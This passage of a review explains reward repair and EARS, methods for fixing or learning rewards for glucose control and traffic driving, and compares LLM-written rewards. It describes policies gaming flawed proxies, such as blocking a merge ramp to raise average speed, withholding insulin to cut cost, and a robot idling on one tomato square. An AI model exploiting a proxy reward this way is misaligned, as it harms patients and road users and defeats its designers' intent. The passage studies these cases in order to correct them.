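repaired reward = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here, s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The correction starts at zero, so the first policy trains on the original proxy. The researchers run this policy and a base policy, and a judge picks the better trajectory from each pair of trajectories. A neural network learns the correction from these choices, a new policy trains on the repaired reward, and the comparison is repeated.

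The correction network minimises

loss = L_pref + λ₁ × mean over D⁺ of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ × mean over D⁻ of [g(τ_better)²]

Here τ is a trajectory, and g(τ) is the total correction along it. D⁺ contains the pairs that the original proxy ranked the same way as the judge, and D⁻ contains the rest.

L_pref is the ordinary preference loss, which is small when the repaired reward makes the judge's choices probable. The λ₁ term penalizes corrections to pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly. For pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, the λ₂ term penalizes changes to the better trajectory's score, so the loss favors lowering the score of the worse one.

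Suppose the average-speed proxy gives a return of 22.5 to a run that blocks the ramp and 20 to one that merges. The judge prefers merging, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives that choice a probability of only 0.08. Either adding 5 points to the merging run or subtracting 5 from the blocking run would raise this probability to 0.92. The loss includes a penalty of 25λ₂ for the addition but none for the subtraction.

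This matters because the merging run usually comes from the base policy, and giving extra reward for everything the base policy does would teach the new policy to copy its faults. In the tomato grid world, the base policy watered only a few tomatoes. When the researchers removed both penalties, the new policy focused on those few and neglected the others.

The researchers prove that once retraining stops changing the policy, the final policy earns at least as much true reward as the base policy. The proof assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and has compared every possible pair of runs. The guarantee is modest, since copying the base policy would meet it. In one of their small examples, the repaired policy beats the base policy, the judge confirms the ranking, and learning stops before the best option has been tried.

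### How well the repairs worked

The researchers tried to repair two proxy rewards, one that favors low cost in glucose control and one that favors high average speed in traffic. They compared their method with alternatives that included learning a reward from scratch, an earlier repair method that uses the ordinary preference loss, and ORPO-style penalties.

On the glucose task, repair performed much better than every rival after two rounds, or 3,042 choices. Across nine repetitions, it beat each rival by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. Its policies were also better than the base policy, which had learned from only a few demonstrations by a conventional controller.

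The traffic results were less clear. After two rounds, or 722 choices, repair did about as well as learning from scratch. It never significantly outperformed every other method, though none significantly outperformed it. Repair may have had no clear advantage because a blocked ramp is so much worse than ordinary merging that almost any set of comparisons reveals the difference.

A reward learned from scratch can be a bad proxy too. In the tomato world, the judge always preferred runs that visited more tomatoes. After 1,800 of the judge's choices, the network had learned to reward standing on any tomato square, so the robot stayed on one.

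The repaired glucose reward still had a fault. When the researchers trained new policies on it for much longer than they had during the repair, the policies eventually got worse. Longer training on the repaired traffic reward did no harm. The researchers advise training for the same number of steps as during the repair, about 1.5 million for glucose. This is sensible, but it avoids the remaining fault without removing it, much as using small networks hid the blocked ramp. Anyone who later trained on the same reward for more steps would need to consult the judge again.

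The repair also requires running each flawed policy to see what it does. The first policy in the glucose task withholds insulin to save money, so the procedure can only begin in a simulator.

### Comparing patients who do not exist

A later method, Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), learns the reward without running any policy. The judge compares imagined trajectories instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with a conversation between two copies of the language model Gemini 3, one playing the person with the goal and the other a facilitator. The two copies choose a few measurable features, write code for each, and guess the range that its total could take over a run.

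An imagined trajectory is just a set of totals drawn at random from those ranges. For insulin, it might be a twenty-day record with 4 hours of low glucose and 100 hours of high glucose. The two trajectories in each pair differ in at most two features, to make the choice easier, and the program picks pairs that the remaining candidate rewards rank differently.

A doctor's choices between glucose outcomes can reveal the trade-off that a glucose reward must contain, without the doctor having to supply a formula. If a doctor prefers 110 hours of high glucose and none of low to 100 hours high and 4 low, the doctor must think an hour of low glucose is more than 2.5 times as bad as an hour of high glucose. If the doctor also prefers 100 hours high and 1 low to 110 high and none low, the ratio must be below 10. Repeating the question with 2 low hours would show whether the ratio is above or below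 5.

The features limit how useful the answers are. In a test that used a formula in place of a human judge, the researchers skipped the conversation and used the simulator's raw variables as features. The trajectory alignment coefficient fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for the glucose health objective and from 0.71 to 0.07 for the cost objective.

The more practical test used a description of the goal in ordinary language, the kind a careful person might write. One method gave the description to a language model and asked it to write the reward directly. EARS gave it to a language model that judged the imagined pairs. The table shows the alignment coefficients, with standard errors over three runs:

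| Objective | Reward written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose: health | 0.27 ± 0.29 | 0.85 ± 0.10 |
| Glucose: cost | 0.79 ± 0.14 | 0.89 ± 0.04 |
| Traffic: speed, safe distances and smooth driving | 0.27 ± 0.04 | −0.03 ± 0.14 |
| Traffic: average speed only | 0.94 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |

Leaving ties aside, the learned reward orders about 92 per cent of pairs correctly when the coefficient is 0.85, and about 64 per cent when it is 0.27. At −0.03, the order is no better than chance.

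### Simple goals and compound goals

Both methods almost perfectly recovered average speed, a single quantity that the simulator reports. They did badly on the other traffic objective, which combines three things. Language models may be able to express simple goals but fail at compound ones, though these results don't establish that.

The glucose results complicate this. The health objective has two ordinary terms, glucose risk and insulin use, and EARS did well on it. But the insulin term is small: at 44 units a day, it would subtract about 1.5 points per step, while the risk under a conventional controller subtracts around 9. The objective is therefore nearly a single goal. That goal has an awkward curve, which may be why rewards written directly varied so much from run to run.

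In traffic, the description may be part of the problem, because it sets the goal as "a sweet spot" between fast traffic, smooth driving and safe gaps but gives no weights. The formula behind it weights hard acceleration ten times as heavily as following too closely. A sensible judge might well do the reverse and would then get a low coefficient, so the result may partly reflect an odd formula. But missing weights cannot be the whole explanation, because a more detailed description that included them brought EARS only to 0.20 ± 0.20, against 0.17 ± 0.01 for the reward written directly.

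The results are also uncertain because, with only three runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean. For the glucose reward written directly, the interval covers almost the entire scale from −1 to 1, and for EARS on the compound traffic goal it runs from about −0.6 to 0.6. The advantage of EARS on glucose health is more believable than its apparent disadvantage in traffic, because only the advantage appeared again with the detailed description, at 0.84 against 0.21.

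The researchers did not train any policies on these rewards. Two of the four objectives, average speed and low cost, are also the flawed proxies from the repair experiments, so a high coefficient on either of them means a method has reproduced the flaw.

### Language models as reward designers

Language models now write many experimental driving rewards. In REvolve, a model writes candidate rewards as code, and an evolutionary search keeps those that score best on drives annotated by people. *DriveMind* describes the results as unconventional but often effective, and warns that the code can be invalid or fit the annotated drives too closely. A second version of REvolve labels its own drives, which risks reinforcing its mistakes. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) uses the best REvolve reward as one of its baselines.

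In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), a language model scores each driving action from 0 to 10, and the program adds a version of that score to the ordinary reward. The model's instructions are to avoid collisions, drive smoothly and hold about 30 metres per second when safe, so a person still chose a fixed target speed. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) has a model write reward terms and judges them by how often the trained car completes its task. The completion rate is a sound check on whether the car arrives, but it gives little information about the number of near misses on the way.

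The models also seem to have learned human designers' habits. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) identifies common components in 200 rewards generated for a racing game, including rewards for smooth driving and for staying near the centre line. Similar shaping made an earlier racing car take poor lines through bends.

Diabetes research has used language models less for this purpose. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* trains them to imitate a reinforcement-learning policy and then uses them to choose insulin doses. The models kept simulated patients' glucose in range 73.5 per cent of the time and gave reasons for their decisions, but they learned from a policy whose reward someone had already chosen. Khamesian and colleagues wrote their many-term reward by hand.

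### Who did the judging?

The main weakness of both reward repair and EARS is that none of the judgements came from clinicians, patients or drivers. The repair experiments used the true-reward formula to make every choice, and EARS used either a formula or Gemini 3 as the judge. The researchers defend this as standard practice and point out that thousands of expert judgements would cost too much.

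A formula can judge some comparisons much more reliably than a person can. If the repair study used the same risk scale as *Correlated Proxies*, two glucose records whose average risk differed by just 0.1 would be about 10 points apart after discounting. The simulated judge would pick the worse record about once in 22,000 comparisons, while a doctor would probably see no difference. The researchers tested a less reliable judge only in the tomato world, where doubling the noise made the policies worse. Doubling the noise would, for example, reduce a judge's accuracy on a given pair from 90 to 75 per cent.

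The formula is, however, worse than a doctor at weighing later events. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so if the discounting restarts in each part of a run, the first day carries about 94 per cent of the weight in a comparison of almost a week. A dangerous low on the third night would then count for very little, though a doctor would hardly ignore it.

Some driving studies do involve people, though on a small scale:

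- In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five students with driving licences watched a simulated car's predicted path and took over when it looked unsafe, illegal or contrary to what they wanted. Drivers may find this easier than comparing recordings, and it catches a mistake before it happens.
- *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) asked 21 people to compare pairs of driving videos in seven scenarios, to see whether a program's rankings looked reasonable. They saw the same simplified overhead view that the program used, so they could not notice a hazard missing from it.
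- *Drive My Way* (2026) asked people how well a driving model matched individual drivers' styles, which is a different question from whether those styles are safe.

*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) learns how a passenger weighs different aspects of a trip, but its passengers are simulated. It assumes that a passenger prefers the trip with the higher average emotion score. A real passenger who never noticed a near miss would presumably score that trip highly.

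Rewards learned from people's judgements have had mixed results in simpler tasks. Muslimani and colleagues trained rewards for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on ratings from six or seven people, which gave an average of 5,700 pairs per person. Policies trained on these rewards reached a return of about 1,010, against 2,540 for policies trained on the true reward. In Lunar Lander, policies trained on a reward learned from one researcher's 148 choices landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time. This was slightly better than the 63 per cent reached when practitioners tuned the reward weights by hand with the coefficient's help.

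The same researchers also taught driving styles in the Gran Turismo racing game, using lap times and collision counts in place of human choices. When the examples favoured aggressive driving, the learned penalty for collisions fell almost to zero. The method will likewise learn to reward dangerous driving if its human judges prefer it, as passengers in a hurry might.

It is also unclear whether people can judge EARS's imagined records at all. The program draws most totals independently, so a doctor might have to assess a patient with type 1 diabetes who took no insulin for twenty days and had perfect glucose throughout. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave a study with human experts to future work.
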